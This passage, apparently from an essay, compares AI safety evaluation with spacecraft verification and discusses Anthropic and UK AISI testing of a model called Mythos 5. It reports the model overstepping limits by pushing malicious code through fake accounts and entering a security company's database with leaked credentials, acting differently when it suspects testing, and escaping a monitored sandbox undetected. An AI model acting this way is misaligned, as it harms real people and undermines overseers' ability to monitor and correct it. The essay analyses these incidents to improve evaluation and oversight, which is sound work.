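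This also makes improvements hard to interpret. In a separate test in July, AISI deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs. Newer models behaved better in later simulations, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this came from better training or from awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

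AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This seems right, because a model that is often wrong about what is real could do real harm if it behaves well only when it thinks a situation is real.

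### Methods that carry over

Independent measurement is as useful for AI as it was for Webb, and the separate audits in Kutasov and colleagues' study are a good example. True independence is harder to arrange for AI, because developers often use AI models to write the test scenarios and grade the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes a review by Claude. Such a review takes little effort and may catch mistakes, but a flaw shared by the reviewer and the reviewed model could stay hidden, as the misplaced lens in Hubble's test instrument did.

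Even a separate measurement may be too imprecise to settle a question. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when a task was legitimately blocked, and another version without them. The second version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found the second version much more usable. Anthropic chose that version, and is now reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. Perkin-Elmer had less excuse for dismissing its contrary readings, because they were far larger than its instruments' errors.

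Developers could also record test exceptions. Anthropic is now adding very long runs, impossible tasks and groups of interacting models to its audits. Someone comparing the earlier audits with the models' expected uses could have listed these gaps as exceptions before release, then asked what failure each might hide. A list alone would not be enough, as Deep Space 2 showed.

Worst-case analysis may be the most valuable method to borrow from spacecraft verification, because it doesn't require anyone to know a model's motives. Evaluators assume that the model will try to do harm and ask whether the safeguards would stop it. AISI does something like this when it tells models to escape from a simulated sandbox (an isolated computing environment) while a monitor watches their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with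 less than 15 percent for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

The model refused to try in 64 percent of runs and escaped undetected in 45 percent of the rest, or about 16 percent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). A worst-case analysis should use the 45 percent, because it doesn't assume that the model will refuse. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The method is also limited because nobody can name the worst credible plan of a system much more capable than its evaluators, whereas spacecraft engineers can usually name a worst credible wind or temperature.

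For the same reason, AI developers have no real equivalent of the engineers' margins. A margin requires a measurable quantity and a known limit, such as the load at which a bracket breaks. Feakins and colleagues add that AI lacks the established standards that other industries use to derive their safety requirements.

### Outside review of Anthropic's claims

Anthropic has also begun to invite outside reviewers. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal review and one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR has since reviewed parts of the August 2026 report.

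In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was low, as Anthropic had claimed, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They based their guess mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or the alignment training. This matters for later deployments because an argument based on limited ability stops holding as models improve.

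METR's reviewers had much narrower access than a NASA standing review board is supposed to have. They relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that METR's conclusions did not change. Even this limited access helped, because the internal version included examples, missing from the public one, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

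Anthropic provided extensive non-public data for a second review, which covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outside reviewers are most useful when they can reach and publish conclusions like this.

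### Deployments that developers can stage, watch and withdraw

The main objection to comparing AI with one-shot spacecraft is that most AI deployments aren't one-shot. A developer can release a model to a few users, watch what happens, and restrict or withdraw it if something goes wrong. Webb's operators similarly unfolded the telescope step by step and paused to study problems.

AISI's incident supports the objection. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute could resume most testing about two months after disclosing the incident. The investigators also had complete records of what the models did, whereas the engineers who investigated the loss of Mars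 Polar Lander had no data from its descent. Anthropic's investigators could restart a model from any point in an incident, change the evidence it saw, and check whether it acted differently.

Releasing an AI system in stages works well when failures are visible, reversible and slow enough for people to respond in time. Many uses meet these conditions, such as drafting letters or writing code that people check before using it. For these uses, a careful gradual release probably gives better evidence than any safety case written beforehand.

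It works less well if nobody notices the failure. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August. Its first search of about 141,000 records had missed the set containing the incident. Anthropic has since added monitors that can halt a test as it runs, which should shorten such delays. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

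An AI model can also do harm before people have time to stop it. The software library removed Mythos 5's malicious package in less than an hour, but by then the model had used credentials leaked from one of the 15 affected systems to enter a security company's database. Removing the package could not undo that intrusion. Developers also can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that define it).

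The objection is weakest for a first critical try. Developers can approach it in stages and learn something from each, but every earlier stage tests the system only while people can still stop it.
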